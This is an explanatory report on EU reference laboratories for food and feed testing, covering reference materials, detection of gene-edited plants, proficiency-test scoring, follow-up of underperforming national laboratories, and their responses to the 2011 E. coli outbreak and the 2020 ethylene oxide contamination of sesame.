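Some reference materials are living organisms. The European Union requires EURLs, where relevant, to keep reference strains of pathogens and collections of plant pests. A strain can change when laboratories grow it repeatedly, so they freeze stocks and regularly start new cultures from them. EURLs may also keep samples of food contact materials, such as plastics, to calibrate equipment.

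When no suitable reference material exists, laboratories have several substitutes, each with a limitation. An analyst can add a known amount of pure toxin to clean flour and measure how much the method recovers, but toxin that a mould produced inside the grain may be harder to extract than added toxin. A laboratory can also keep a large batch of its own material and measure it every week. This reveals drift but not an error that was there from the start.

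For GM plants, laboratories can use a plasmid instead of flour as a reference material. A plasmid of this kind is a small ring of DNA containing the target sequence, and bacteria can copy it in large amounts. In 2022 the EURL GMFF was preparing to send out plasmid control samples for new maize and soybean events, which would bring the number released to four. A laboratory can use a plasmid to calibrate its DNA measurement, but not to test whether it extracts DNA properly from food.

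### Plants whose DNA changes could be natural

The test for T25 works because the plant's inserted DNA sits at a place in the genome where it does not otherwise occur. Plants from new genomic techniques may have no such mark, because similar changes also arise in nature and in ordinary breeding. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place, sometimes by a single letter of the genetic code. Cisgenesis inserts DNA that breeders could also have brought in by crossing.

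The ENGL reviewed the problem in 2019, mostly on theoretical grounds, and again after more experimental evidence had appeared. The second review, *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis*, concluded in 2023 that testing can't support traceability for all of these products. If two plants have identical DNA sequences, no analytical method can show which one came from a laboratory.

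Analysts can often still detect such a plant if they know which letters of its DNA have changed, although a very short change can make it hard to design a reliable test that also measures how much of the plant is in a sample. They may be unable to prove where the change came from, because databases of plant DNA are incomplete and a sequence that seems unique today may later be found in an old variety. The ENGL therefore warns that evidence based on sequences that are not unique may fail in court.

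A better reference material would not solve this problem, because a natural mutant with the same sequence as the edited plant would give the same signal. This would be true even if a laboratory calibrated its test perfectly with flour from the edited plant, and the test had excellent repeatability and a very low limit of detection.

Unknown products are even harder to test for. Laboratories first screen for conventional GM plants by testing for genetic elements that many of them share, but edited plants without foreign DNA have no such common element. Each known change needs its own method, and a single plant can contain several changes that separate in later generations. Newer sequencing technology can search for many changes at once, but it generally does not measure amounts and works poorly on foods with several ingredients.

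Members of the European Parliament from several political groups questioned the lack of a Commission programme to detect and trace these plants. They arranged a discussion between scientists and the director of the JRC, according to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GMOs and seeds. More research could produce fuller databases and better tests for known changes. The European Network of GMO Laboratories published a report on sequencing for GMO traceability in 2025. The objection is reasonable for plants with unusual sequences, but research cannot distinguish between plants whose sequences are identical.

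### What the 2026 law does about detection

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites the ENGL's findings and divides these plants into two categories.

Category 1 covers plants that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding. For targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 DNA letters, while deletions can be of any size. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such changes. The total, including changes from cisgenesis, may not exceed 20 for each basic set of chromosomes. A plant bred to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1.

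The rules on GMOs will not apply to category 1 plants, so their developers will not have to supply a detection method. Before a plant's release, the authorities will instead check documents, including information on its DNA sequence. The Commission will list approved plants in a public database, and seed sellers must print "NGT-1" and an identification number on the label. Food from these plants will not need a GMO label. But organic farmers will not be allowed to use the plants, so organic producers and inspectors will depend on seed labels and records wherever a test can't distinguish these plants from others.

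All other plants from these techniques fall into category 2 and stay under the GMO rules, with some changes. The applicant must still provide a method, but the performance requirements can be adapted if the applicant shows that identifying the plant or measuring its share is not feasible. The EURL will judge whether that claim is justified and must publish its assessment, which should discourage applicants from asking for easier requirements without good reason.

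The categories do not match what laboratories can detect. An insertion of 20 letters can take about a trillion forms, far more than the number of positions in the maize genome, so some category 1 plants may have a unique sequence that a laboratory could find. But a change of one letter can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. That plant belongs to category 2 and needs authorisation and labelling, although the same mutation can arise without genome editing. The adapted requirements matter most for plants like this.

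The criteria that will replace the usual ones are still undecided. The Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* plans detailed rules for early 2028, and the EURL must publish guidance by the date of application. Until then, as the European Commission confirms, the existing GMO rules cover all plants produced by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis, including those that no laboratory can distinguish from conventional ones.

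## Proficiency tests and how laboratories are scored

A laboratory can follow a validated method and still report a wrong result. An analyst may calibrate with an old standard, confuse two similar substances or enter a number in the wrong unit. Proficiency tests exist to expose such mistakes. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories without telling them what it contains. The organiser then scores each result against an assigned value, which is its best estimate of the true value.

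Validation trials, such as those for GM plant tests, also use several laboratories and blind samples, but they evaluate the method, so every participant follows the same written procedure. *Extensive Evaluation of a Method for Quantitative Measurement of Aflatoxins* describes such a trial for mould toxins in animal urine, where analysts had to complete worksheets based on the method's standard procedure. In a proficiency test, each laboratory normally uses its own routine method, and a poor score counts against the laboratory.

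When EU rules introduced a powder that stands in for dry food in tests of plastic packaging, the JRC's laboratory for food contact materials ran a validation of the method in 2012 and the first proficiency test in 2013 (Simoneau, 2015, *Annual report 2014 of the EURL-FCM*). The participating laboratories' results varied widely although the method was sound, so the JRC repeated the proficiency test in 2014 with similar material.

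### How a round works

The EURL for pesticides in cereals and feed, at DTU Food in Denmark, runs a proficiency test every year. *EUPT Proficiency Test EUPT-CF19, 2025 Pesticide Residues in Rye Kernels* (Poulsen and Ninga, 2025) describes the latest one.

Preparation began in 2024, when a centre at Aarhus University grew rye and sprayed it with 20 pesticides. Residues from field spraying are harder to imitate than residues added with a pipette, because the plant has had time to absorb and break down the chemicals. Some residue levels were too low to be useful, so DTU Food added more of those pesticides in the laboratory, along with a few that had not been sprayed in the field. Its staff mixed the grain, weighed it into 100-gram bottles and froze them.

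DTU Food then had to show that all the bottles were alike. It picked ten at random and analysed two portions from each. The material passes if the results vary little more between bottles than between two portions from the same bottle.

The pesticides also had to remain stable until the deadline. DTU Food measured them on the day of dispatch, two weeks later and at the end. To pass, a pesticide's average could change by no more than 0.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation used for scoring, so decay could shift a laboratory's score by at most 0.3. All the pesticides passed at −18 °C. Two failed at room temperature, but laboratories had instructions to keep the rye frozen.

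The bottles went out on 27 January 2025 to laboratories in 29 EU and EFTA countries, and to a few elsewhere. They came with a list of 174 compulsory and 62 voluntary pesticides that the rye might contain. Each laboratory declared in advance which pesticides it would look for, and had five weeks to report its results. It had to use its routine methods and could not discuss the test with other participants until the preliminary report came out. The final report followed in December.

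EU law obliges both NRLs and the official laboratories that test cereals for pesticides to take part in these rounds. For pesticides, the EURL therefore sees directly how the lowest tier of laboratories performs and does not have to rely on tests that the NRLs organise.

### From a result to a z-score

Most chemical rounds use the z-score, which expresses a laboratory's error as a multiple of σ:

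z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result. A z-score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is questionable, and one of 3 or more is unacceptable.

Suppose a round tests cadmium in food, and the assigned value is 0.100 mg/kg. A common way to set σ is the Horwitz-Thompson rule, which is based on the observation that laboratories disagree more at lower concentrations. The rule sets σ at about 16% of the assigned value at 1 mg/kg and at a constant 22% below 0.12 mg/kg, so σ for this round is 0.022 mg/kg. The EU pesticide rounds instead set σ at 25% of the assigned value, which would make it 0.025 mg/kg.

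| Result (mg/kg) | z with σ = 0.022 | z with σ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | −1.82, acceptable | −1.60, acceptable |
| 0.150 | 2.27, questionable | 2.00, acceptable |
| 0.170 | 3.18, unacceptable | 2.80, questionable |

The same result of 0.150 passes under one rule but not under the other. The share of acceptable results therefore means little unless the reader knows which σ was used to score them.

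### Who chooses σ

The organiser chooses σ, and should do so before seeing the results. If σ were the spread of the results in that round, a careless group of laboratories would produce a large σ and most of them would pass. If the laboratories all improved together, σ would shrink and their scores might not change.

A fixed σ avoids this, but someone still has to decide how much error is tolerable. The pesticide EURLs base their 25% on experience from earlier rounds. Sorbo and Ciprotti explain in *Proficiency testing as a tool to assess quality of data* that the Horwitz-Thompson rule bases σ only on the concentration, regardless of the element or the food. Their laboratory, the former EURL for chemical elements in food of animal origin in Rome, set lower values for each combination of element and food, because NRLs should perform better than ordinary laboratories.

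At 25%, a laboratory passes with anything from half to one and a half times the assigned value. Inspectors need more accurate results than that. Suppose the legal limit for a pesticide is 0.05 mg/kg and the rye contains 0.08. A laboratory that reports 0.042 gets a z-score of −1.9 and passes, but in a real inspection it would have cleared an illegal load.

Under the 25% rule, a result of zero scores −4 whatever the assigned value, so a laboratory that reports too little cannot score worse than −4. The pesticide rounds give −4 to any laboratory that looked for a pesticide and missed it.

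### Yes-or-no tests: Salmonella in 2025

A z-score is calculated from a numerical result, but a laboratory that tests for Salmonella usually reports only whether the bacteria are present. The organiser therefore sends each laboratory several samples and counts the correct answers.

In June 2025, EURL-Salmonella sent 14 samples of chicken faeces to each of 35 NRLs, from the 27 Member States and eight other countries. Diddens and Mooijman (2025), in *Interim summary report EURL-Salmonella Proficiency Test Primary Production Stage 2025*, give the criteria:

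| Samples | Number | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| No Salmonella added | 4 | None reported positive |
| Low level | 6 | At least 3 reported positive |
| High level | 4 | At least 3 reported positive |

The pass mark for low-level samples is set low to allow for chance. The EURL had added about 21 bacteria to each sample, but it estimated that an average of only 0.8 survived two weeks in the refrigerator. At that average, about 45% of the samples would contain no live Salmonella, and even a perfect laboratory would report those as negative.

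The laboratories did much better than that, finding Salmonella in 195 of the 210 low-level samples and 139 of the 140 high-level samples. Many probably started before the last permitted day, so more of the bacteria were still alive.

Thirty-four of the 35 laboratories passed. The other reported Salmonella in a sample that had none. Contamination from a neighbouring sample or a swapped label could have caused this, but the EURL had not yet contacted the laboratory when Diddens and Mooijman wrote their report.

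With only four negative samples, a laboratory that wrongly reports Salmonella in one in ten clean samples would still pass this part of the test about two times in three. A single round is therefore good at finding laboratories with serious problems but much worse at finding those with occasional ones.

### Pesticides in rye in 2025

DTU Food received results from 150 EU and EFTA laboratories and scored them for 21 pesticides. It rated 91% of the results acceptable, 3% questionable and 6% unacceptable.

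Some of the failures had little to do with the quality of the measurement. One laboratory reported 40 mg/kg of the fungicide fludioxonil, where the assigned value was 0.044 mg/kg. Its other results were also roughly a thousand times too high, so it had probably reported micrograms as milligrams. None of its results for the 18 compulsory pesticides it found was acceptable, although in the right unit its fludioxonil result would have been 0.040 mg/kg and would have passed easily.

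Other laboratories reported pesticides that were not in the sample. Poulsen and Ninga list 25 such results and suggest a likely cause for 17 of them. In eight cases the laboratory probably confused two isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. In the other nine it seems to have followed the legal definition of a residue, which can count a pesticide and its breakdown products as one. The rye contained only the breakdown products, and laboratories were supposed to report each substance separately. A laboratory that made this mistake may still be reliable in official controls, where the legal definition applies.

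The two hardest pesticides were mefentrifluconazole, which was new to the list, and a breakdown product of spirotetramat. Only 79% and 77% of their results, respectively, were acceptable, largely because 12 laboratories missed each one.

Most of the failures would probably have occurred with a stricter σ too. Excluding outliers, the laboratories' results had an average spread of about 20%. If all the results had followed a bell curve with that spread, only about 1% would have fallen outside the acceptable range at a σ of 25%, and about 3% at 22%. In fact 9% did, which suggests outright mistakes such as wrong units and missed substances.

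### PFAS in 2026

The JRC's laboratory for food contact materials ran a proficiency test in a newer field, the analysis of PFAS. These are very persistent chemicals, some of which make packaging resistant to grease. It asked laboratories to measure six PFAS in methanol and to identify 18 others, and 21 laboratories submitted results (Pokorska, Bratinova and colleagues, 2026, *Report of the EURL FCM proficiency test FCM-25/01*).

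This round also used zeta scores. A zeta score divides the laboratory's error by the combined uncertainty of its result and the assigned value, so it shows whether the laboratory knows how accurate it is. Suppose the assigned value for the earlier cadmium example is 0.100 ± 0.010. A laboratory that reported 0.150 ± 0.060 would have a zeta score of about 1.6, which is acceptable. If it claimed an uncertainty of only ± 0.020, its score would be about 4.5. Laboratories could lower their zeta scores by overstating their uncertainty, so Pokorska and colleagues also scored the reported uncertainties.

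Between 79% and 89% of participants had satisfactory zeta scores, depending on the substance. But only 14 of the 21 laboratories measured PFTeDA, one of the six. Laboratories were also less successful at identifying some of the additional substances, including the fluorotelomer sulfonates. The samples were solutions in methanol, which are easier to test than real packaging because laboratories don't have to extract the PFAS from paper or plastic.

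### Whether performance has improved

The annual pesticide rounds offer a series with the same σ throughout. Poulsen and Ninga give these figures for the last seven:

| Round | Material | Laboratories | Acceptable z-scores | Spread of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF13 | Rye or oats (the organisers give both) | 149 | 93% | 18% |
| CF14 | Rice | 156 | 91% | 19% |
| CF15 | Rapeseed cake | 129 | 87% | 30% |
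| CF16 | Barley | 151 | 89% | 22% |
| CF17 | Wheat | 149 | 92% | 18% |
| CF18 | Wheat straw | 90 | 92% | 23% |
| CF19 | Rye | 151 | 91% | 20% |

Poulsen and Ninga write that performance has risen over the last three rounds, but the share of acceptable scores looks flat, at 92%, 92% and 91%. The lowest figure came with rapeseed cake, an oily material difficult to analyse, so the choice of material seems to affect the results more than any change in skill does.

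Laboratories may have improved somewhat even though their scores stayed flat, because the compulsory list grew from 160 to 174 pesticides over these rounds. The material and the pesticides change each round, so the test can't separate improvement from changes in the task.

The laboratory in Rome made a fairer comparison. Between 2006 and 2018 it ran 30 exercises on metals in foods such as milk, meat and fish, and regularly repeated the same foods. Sorbo and Ciprotti compared only rounds with the same food, in the same form and with similar concentrations. The share of satisfactory scores rose, and the results moved closer together. From 2010 the spread in the meat rounds was smaller than the organisers' target σ.

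This is the best evidence of improvement among the series described here, although it comes from the people who ran the programme. It fits their explanation that regular tests and follow-up made the laboratories better. But average scores can also rise without any laboratory improving if weak ones drop out, as Westgard, a website on quality in medical laboratories, points out. This is less likely among NRLs, which have to take part, but a government can still replace a poor laboratory with a good one. That would help consumers just as much, but it would be little evidence of the value of training.

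Laboratories may also buy similar instruments, which would make their results agree more closely even if all the instruments had the same fault. Or they may learn how to do well in tests. An organiser could rule out some of these explanations by following only the laboratories that took part in every round, and by checking the assigned values against an independent source.

### Laboratories know that it is a test

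A laboratory can easily recognise a test sample from an EURL. It can then give the sample to its best analyst, repeat the measurement and check the calculation twice, steps it might skip for an ordinary sample on a busy day.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared how laboratories perform when they know they are being tested and when they don't. They sent blood samples with known lead levels to up to 42 clinical laboratories. Some samples arrived openly as a proficiency test, and others from the same batches were disguised as blood from ordinary patients. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the open tests and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

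In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently in the two tests. Seven passed the open test overall but would have failed the disguised one. Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter to patients, but two of those seven laboratories had gross discrepancies that needed investigation.

The study is 25 years old and concerns medical laboratories, so its fourfold gap may not apply to tests for pesticides in rye. Official food laboratories work under different rules and may have less reason to hurry. But they have the same incentive, so a declared test probably shows a laboratory's best work.

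The pesticide EURLs instruct laboratories to use their routine methods on test samples, but they can hardly enforce this. Parsons and colleagues suggest occasionally sending disguised samples as a deterrent. For food, an inspector would have to submit the material as an official sample, in normal packaging and with believable paperwork. This would be expensive for 150 laboratories but feasible for a few each year. An NRL would be well placed to arrange it because it knows the inspectors and laboratories in its country.

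Another remedy is to withhold the name of the substance, so that laboratories cannot prepare for it. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* that analysts who know the target in advance can clean their instruments and make fresh standards for it. The researchers instead sent 14 American veterinary laboratories a description of sick cattle, an image of brain tissue, and samples of brain and liver, and the laboratories had to work out what to test for.

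Thirteen of the 14 laboratories correctly identified lead poisoning. The other suspected lead but ruled it out after a subcontractor reported 0.24 micrograms per gram of liver, when the organisers had added 16. An ordinary round would have caught the same bad measurement, but it would not have shown whether the other 13 could choose the right analysis. The pesticide rounds partly test this, since laboratories know which 236 substances are possible but not which are present.

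### When the consensus is wrong

In many rounds, the organiser calculates the assigned value from the participants' own results, using an average that gives little weight to extreme ones. In the pesticide rounds, the organiser also leaves out results from laboratories outside the EU and EFTA, and any result more than ten times the assigned value.

Scoring laboratories against their consensus works well when they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not when most of them share the same one. If food contains 0.100 mg/kg of cadmium but most laboratories use a method that loses 40% of it, the consensus is 0.060 mg/kg, and σ, set at 22% of the consensus, is about 0.013 mg/kg. A laboratory that reports the true value then scores 3.03 and fails, while the laboratories that report about 0.060 mg/kg pass.

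Adding participants makes a consensus value more stable but does not remove an error that the laboratories share. The standard uncertainty of the value is 1.25 × s / √p, where s is the spread of the results and p is the number of participants. With a spread of 20%, the uncertainty is about 2.4% for 110 laboratories and 7.5% for 11. Sciensano used the consensus of participants in a 2022 test of metals in salt with only 11 laboratories. If the spread there was 20%, the assigned value could easily have been off by enough to move every z-score by a third of a point.

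In the rye round, the consensus for the herbicide aclonifen may have been too low. The assigned value was 0.249 mg/kg, with an uncertainty of only 0.006. Measurements by the organiser, DTU Food, averaged 0.314 when it compared the bottles and 0.362 when it checked stability. Those checks only have to show that the material is uniform and stable, not measure the exact concentration, so the organiser's values may be the ones that are wrong. But if 0.362 was correct, a laboratory that reported 0.160 received an acceptable score of −1.4 when it should have received a questionable −2.2. For most of the other pesticides, the organiser's values were closer to the consensus.

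Sometimes the laboratories disagree so much that there is no consensus to use. In one test, DTU Food asked for a separate result for alpha-cypermethrin, one pair of the isomers that make up the insecticide cypermethrin. Of the 51 laboratories that had said they would look for it, only 15 reported a result by the deadline, and the highest result was more than ten times the lowest. Many laboratories apparently didn't realise which peak on the chart to measure. DTU Food gave no scores for the substance.

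An organiser can check the participants' consensus value against the amount of a substance it added to the sample. Sorbo and Ciprotti did this for cadmium and lead in two rounds on milk, and the consensus was within 5% of the expected value each time. They also derived values from certified reference materials, which agreed less closely. For lead in the second round, the expected value was 27.3 micrograms per kilogram, the consensus was 28.0, and the value based on the reference material was 31.0. Sorbo and Ciprotti regard the values as comparable, and none of the differences would have changed many scores.

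Where a suitable reference material exists, the safest solution is to use it as the test sample. EURL-HM, the JRC's former laboratory for heavy metals, did this in a test on fish. It bought powdered tuna from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had already established most of the values, then rebottled and relabelled it so that participants could not look up the answers.

### What a round leaves out

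Each round covers a few substances in one material. The rye test, for example, produced scores for 21 pesticides. A good score for rye does not prove that a laboratory can test oranges.

The scores also leave out laboratories that did not look for a substance. For the fungicide mefentrifluconazole, 66 of the 150 laboratories did not include it in their analysis. They received no z-score, so they did not lower the 79% share of acceptable results. Only about 44% of all 150 laboratories showed that they could measure it properly. Grain containing the fungicide might pass inspection in one country mainly because the local laboratory never tests for it.

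DTU Food deals with this by judging breadth as well as accuracy. A laboratory enters category A only if it looks for at least 90% of the compulsory pesticides, correctly finds and measures at least 90% of those present, and reports none that are absent. In 2025, only 58% of laboratories qualified. Category A laboratories also receive an overall score, the average of their squared z-scores, and 86% of them achieved the best grade. This suggests that laboratories fell short more on the range of pesticides they could test for than on accuracy.

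Organisers also change the test material from year to year, and the 2026 pesticide round uses oats. Over a decade this covers a good part of what official laboratories analyse, but a laboratory may wait years before a particular food is used again. Hoffmans, Alewijn and colleagues (2022) report in *National Reference Laboratories Wageningen Food Safety Research* that the Dutch NRLs at Wageningen also joined tests by other organisers in 2021, because the EURLs' tests were sometimes too limited. Most of their z-scores were satisfactory. This works only if another organiser offers a suitable test, and Sorbo and Ciprotti found that commercial tests for metals in food fell well short of demand.

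## How the EU laboratory guides national laboratories, in routine work and in emergencies

When an NRL does badly in a proficiency test, the EURL can ask for an explanation, offer training and inform the Commission. Only the national authorities can order the laboratory to change its method or stop testing, and they also decide what happens to the food.

### What passes down and what comes back

Articles 94 and 101 of the Official Controls Regulation give EURLs and NRLs similar tasks, one level apart.

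| Task | EURL (Article 94) | NRL (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Gives NRLs guidance and coordinates the introduction of new methods | Coordinates official laboratories so that their methods improve and converge |
| Materials | Provides NRLs with reference materials | Where relevant, checks reagents and lists available reference substances |
| Comparison tests | Organises them, follows them up and informs the Commission and Member States | Takes part; where appropriate, organises its own and informs the competent authorities |
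| Training | Trains NRL staff, and others if needed | Attends; where necessary, trains the staff of official laboratories |
| Advice | Assists the Commission | Assists the competent authorities |
| Outbreaks | Confirms diagnoses and characterises microbes | Does the same for the country that designated it |

Article 94 does not let an EURL give instructions. The Regulation itself requires an NRL to cooperate with the EURL. The EURL's methods have some legal weight because Article 34 ranks them above purely national ones, and the Commission can give a method more force by writing it into EU law.

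The Regulation is more specific about how information passes from the EURL to national laboratories than about how it returns. An NRL must pass on the EURL's information, but it has no explicit duty to report problems to the EURL, only a general duty to collaborate. If an official laboratory finds that a method fails in coffee, the EURL learns of it only if the laboratory tells its NRL and the NRL tells the EURL.

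The EU laboratory regularly guides national laboratories through meetings and comparison tests. EURL-AP, the EURL for animal proteins in feed, sends participants a draft report on each proficiency test, takes their comments into account and discusses the final version at its annual workshop. The Dutch national reference laboratory for milk in turn advises official laboratories and helps them with quality control, according to Wageningen Food Safety Research (2024).

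### When an NRL fails a proficiency test

Wageningen Food Safety Research's *Follow-up protocol* (2019) sets out how the EURL for mycotoxins and plant toxins responds to poor results. The protocol applies a procedure that the Commission wrote when EURLs were still called Community reference laboratories.

The definition of underperformance is broad. An NRL underperforms if it gets a questionable z-score, reports a false positive or a false negative, or fails to take part. It also underperforms if it measures only some of the toxins requested. The scores alone would not show this, because they leave out substances that a laboratory did not look for.

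The procedure has four main steps:

1. The EURL publishes the test report and asks the NRL what went wrong. The NRL has one month to send a detailed analysis of the cause, its planned corrections, a timetable and a way to check that the corrections work.
2. The EURL decides whether to close the case. Up to this point, it keeps the exchange confidential.
3. If the explanation is not enough, the EURL chooses a further measure, such as a repeat test, a visit or training, and then assesses the NRL again. After a visit, it sends a report to the NRL and the Commission.
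4. If the NRL underperforms repeatedly, fails to correct the problem or doesn't cooperate fully, the EURL sends the file to the Commission's department for health and food safety. The Commission informs the competent authority in the NRL's country and requires it to take appropriate action.

A laboratory that reported micrograms as milligrams could probably resolve the problem at the second step by showing that it now checks its units. One that loses a fifth of the toxin during extraction would have to change its procedure and then take a new measurement to find out whether the change had worked. EURL-AP also asks every underperforming NRL to look for a scientific explanation and offers to help find a solution.

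News of an NRL's persistent failure can take a long time to reach the Commission. The Wageningen protocol sets only one fixed deadline, a month for the first reply, and does not define how many failures count as "repeated". The EURL runs its tests yearly, so an NRL could give poor results in two or more rounds before the EURL sends the NRL's file to the Commission. Wageningen's WFSR and BVL, a German federal office that also hosts an EURL, wrote the *Common EURL Protocol for Proficiency Testing* (2020). It includes an evaluation over several years, which should make it easier to tell a lasting weakness from one bad round.

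The protocol does not mention audits, but the competent authority can audit the NRL under the Regulation and may eventually have to withdraw its designation. The Commission can separately audit how a Member State carries out official controls. A poor score does not automatically trigger either kind of audit.

The public can't see which laboratories did badly, because the test report names the participants but gives their results under codes. The Commission receives the codes for the NRLs, so it can identify the weak ones from the start, although it doesn't see their explanations. An NRL's explanation for failing to detect a toxin can stay between it and the EURL, but the EURL always forwards an NRL's reason for missing a workshop to the Commission.

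Some institutes host both an EURL and an NRL, so they would have to follow up their own failures. In Rome, for example, one laboratory is both the EURL for E. coli and the Italian NRL, according to Istituto Superiore di Sanità's *National Reference Laboratory for E. coli*. The Wageningen protocol has no separate procedure for an NRL in the same institute as the EURL, though an outside reviewer would be a simple safeguard.

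When an official laboratory fails, its NRL is responsible for the follow-up, even if the EURL organised the test.

### When a trader disputes a result

Under Article 35 of the Official Controls Regulation, an importer whose wheat fails an official test has the right to a second expert opinion, at their own expense. This right guarantees a review of the documents, in which another recognised and qualified expert checks the sampling and analysis.

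A second measurement requires enough of the original sample. If the importer asks during sampling, the authority must take enough for a second measurement where that is appropriate and technically feasible, or tell the importer that it can't. Ground wheat is easy to divide, and the toxins in it are fairly stable. Salmonella is harder to retest because the bacteria can die in storage or be in only one part of the sample, so a negative second test would not prove that the first was wrong.

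If the second expert disagrees with the official result, a Member State may allow the importer to request a further review by another official laboratory, including a new analysis where appropriate. The importer also pays for this review. Article 35 doesn't mention reference laboratories, but a Member State can use its NRL for the review if it has also designated the NRL as an official laboratory. The authority can also ask the NRL for scientific help with the case.

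The EURL has no formal role in disputes between Member States over test results. The 2004 Regulation required its predecessors to assist the Commission "especially in cases where Member States contest the results of analyses". The 2017 Regulation kept the duty to assist but dropped those words. The Commission can still ask an EURL for its view, but the answer doesn't bind either country.

The competent authority makes the decision, and the importer can appeal under national law. In the meantime, the authority must still act promptly against any risk. A new measurement may not settle the dispute, because two competent laboratories with different measurement uncertainties can disagree about whether feed containing, for example, 0.13% GM maize is in breach.

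### E. coli O104:H4 in 2011

In May 2011, people in Hamburg began falling ill with bloody diarrhoea, and some developed kidney failure. The cause was O104:H4, a rare strain of E. coli that produces Shiga toxin. The outbreak made 3,842 people ill and killed 53, according to *EHEC Outbreak 2011* by Adolphs, Alt and colleagues (2011) at the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which hosts the German NRL for E. coli.

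| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Germany's public health institute notifies the federal food safety bodies of rising case numbers |
| 26 May | Hamburg alerts all Member States to Shiga toxin-producing E. coli on Spanish cucumbers |
| 30 May | The German NRL finds that the bacteria on the cucumbers are not the outbreak strain |
| 31 May | The BfR and the French agency ANSES have a rapid test for food |
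| 1 June | The Commission announces a method from the EURL in Rome |
| 5 June | Lower Saxony advises people not to eat sprouts |
| 24 June | France reports cases among people who had eaten sprouts |
| 26 July | German authorities declare the outbreak over |

The Rome laboratory already had a method to build on, which Caprioli (2012) describes in *Infections with Shiga toxin producing E.coli (STEC)*. Analysts let any bacteria in the food multiply, then use PCR to look for the genes for Shiga toxin and for a gene called eae, which helps many dangerous strains attach to the gut. They then test for five common groups of E. coli. The outbreak strain had a toxin gene but no eae, because it attached to the gut in a different way, and it belonged to none of the five groups.

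The laboratory kept the first stage and replaced the tests for the five groups with tests for one O104 gene and one H4 gene. It designed the H4 test from a sequence in a public database. The O104 test came from a 2010 paper on a set of gene tests, which Adolphs and colleagues describe as joint work between ANSES and the German NRL. Part of the EU method therefore came from national laboratories.

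In *Statement by Commissioner Dalli on the E. coli outbreak*, Dalli (2011), then the EU's health commissioner, credited the EURL with cutting detection from about six days to 48 hours, after about a week of development. The German test was ready ten days after the notification of 21 May. According to Adolphs and colleagues, 48 hours was enough only to clear a sample, and suspect samples took another one to three days while analysts isolated and confirmed the strain. If Dalli's six days included confirmation, the improvement was smaller than he implied.

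An earlier test for the outbreak strain might have prevented the alert about Spanish cucumbers, since the first analysis had found a dangerous type of E. coli but not that strain. Investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts, and then to fenugreek seeds from Egypt, through restaurant meals and delivery records rather than the new tests. Laboratories across Germany examined more than 8,000 samples of vegetables, sprouts and seeds. The German NRL found the strain in seven of its 652 samples, and all seven came from patients' households or from food contaminated by infected catering staff.

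Seeds, the probable source of the outbreak, were much harder to test than salad. The bacteria were probably few, dormant and unevenly spread, and some may have been inside the seeds. The EURL organised a trial using seeds naturally contaminated with other Shiga toxin-producing E. coli. None of the eight laboratories, including the EURL, could reproduce the EURL's preliminary results. Developing a usable method for salad took about a week, but by the end of 2011 the laboratories still had no reliable method for seeds.

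The EURL may also have read too much into the negative results. TheJournal.ie's *"No proof" that vegetables to blame for E.coli outbreak* reports that, when 19 people had died, the EURL said laboratory analyses did not support contaminated vegetables as the source and alarm about eating them was unjustified. It was right about the cucumbers, but the tests could easily miss a few bacteria in a large batch, so negative results were weak grounds for reassuring people about vegetables in general.

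Even with a method available, not every country could use it. Surveys of 32 European countries found that national laboratories could confirm a patient's infection with this strain in 11 countries before the outbreak, 14 during it and 22 six months later. These figures cover medical laboratories, but food laboratories also need primers, control strains and practice before they can use a new test. The Rome laboratory's accredited methods now include detection of O104:H4, according to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità.

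### Ethylene oxide in sesame seeds from 2020

Ethylene oxide is a gas that kills bacteria and insects. Some countries allow its use on dry foods, but the EU bans this use because the gas can cause cancer and damage DNA. In September 2020, Belgium reported high levels in sesame seeds from India, where exporters may have used the gas to kill Salmonella.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2020 | Belgium alerts the other Member States |
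| 9 October 2020 | The Commission, Member States and the EURL for pesticide residues discuss which laboratories can test for it |
| 26 October 2020 | Indian sesame needs a certificate based on a test, and Member States must check half of all consignments at the border |
| December 2020 | The EURLs for pesticides publish a report on ethylene oxide and its analysis |
| End of January 2021 | The number of notifications about ethylene oxide reaches 477 |

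The affected seeds had reached 24 Member States, many of whose laboratories did not normally test for ethylene oxide. The analysis was complicated and too expensive for routine monitoring, according to *Recalls of sesame seed products due to pesticide residues* (Laaninen, 2021), a briefing for the European Parliament. This may be why fumigation with the gas went unnoticed. EU auditors who visited India in 2014 and 2018 did not report any, and the EURLs could not establish how long it had been going on.

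The EURL's first contribution was to tell NRLs and official laboratories which laboratories could perform the analysis, so authorities without a suitable laboratory knew where to send their samples. It agreed to do this at the October meeting, according to the European Commission's *Food and Feed Crisis Coordinators meeting of 9 October 2020* (2021). Official methods were left to the EURL's work programme for 2021.

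Laboratories also had to report the same quantity. Ethylene oxide evaporates and reacts easily, and much of it turns into 2-chloroethanol, which stays in the food for longer. The legal limit therefore applies to the sum of both substances, expressed as ethylene oxide. Most positive results come from 2-chloroethanol, according to safefood's *What is ethylene oxide and why is it an issue?*

A molecule of 2-chloroethanol weighs almost twice as much as one of ethylene oxide, so analysts multiply its amount by about 0.55 before adding it to the sum:

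total = ethylene oxide + 0.55 × 2-chloroethanol

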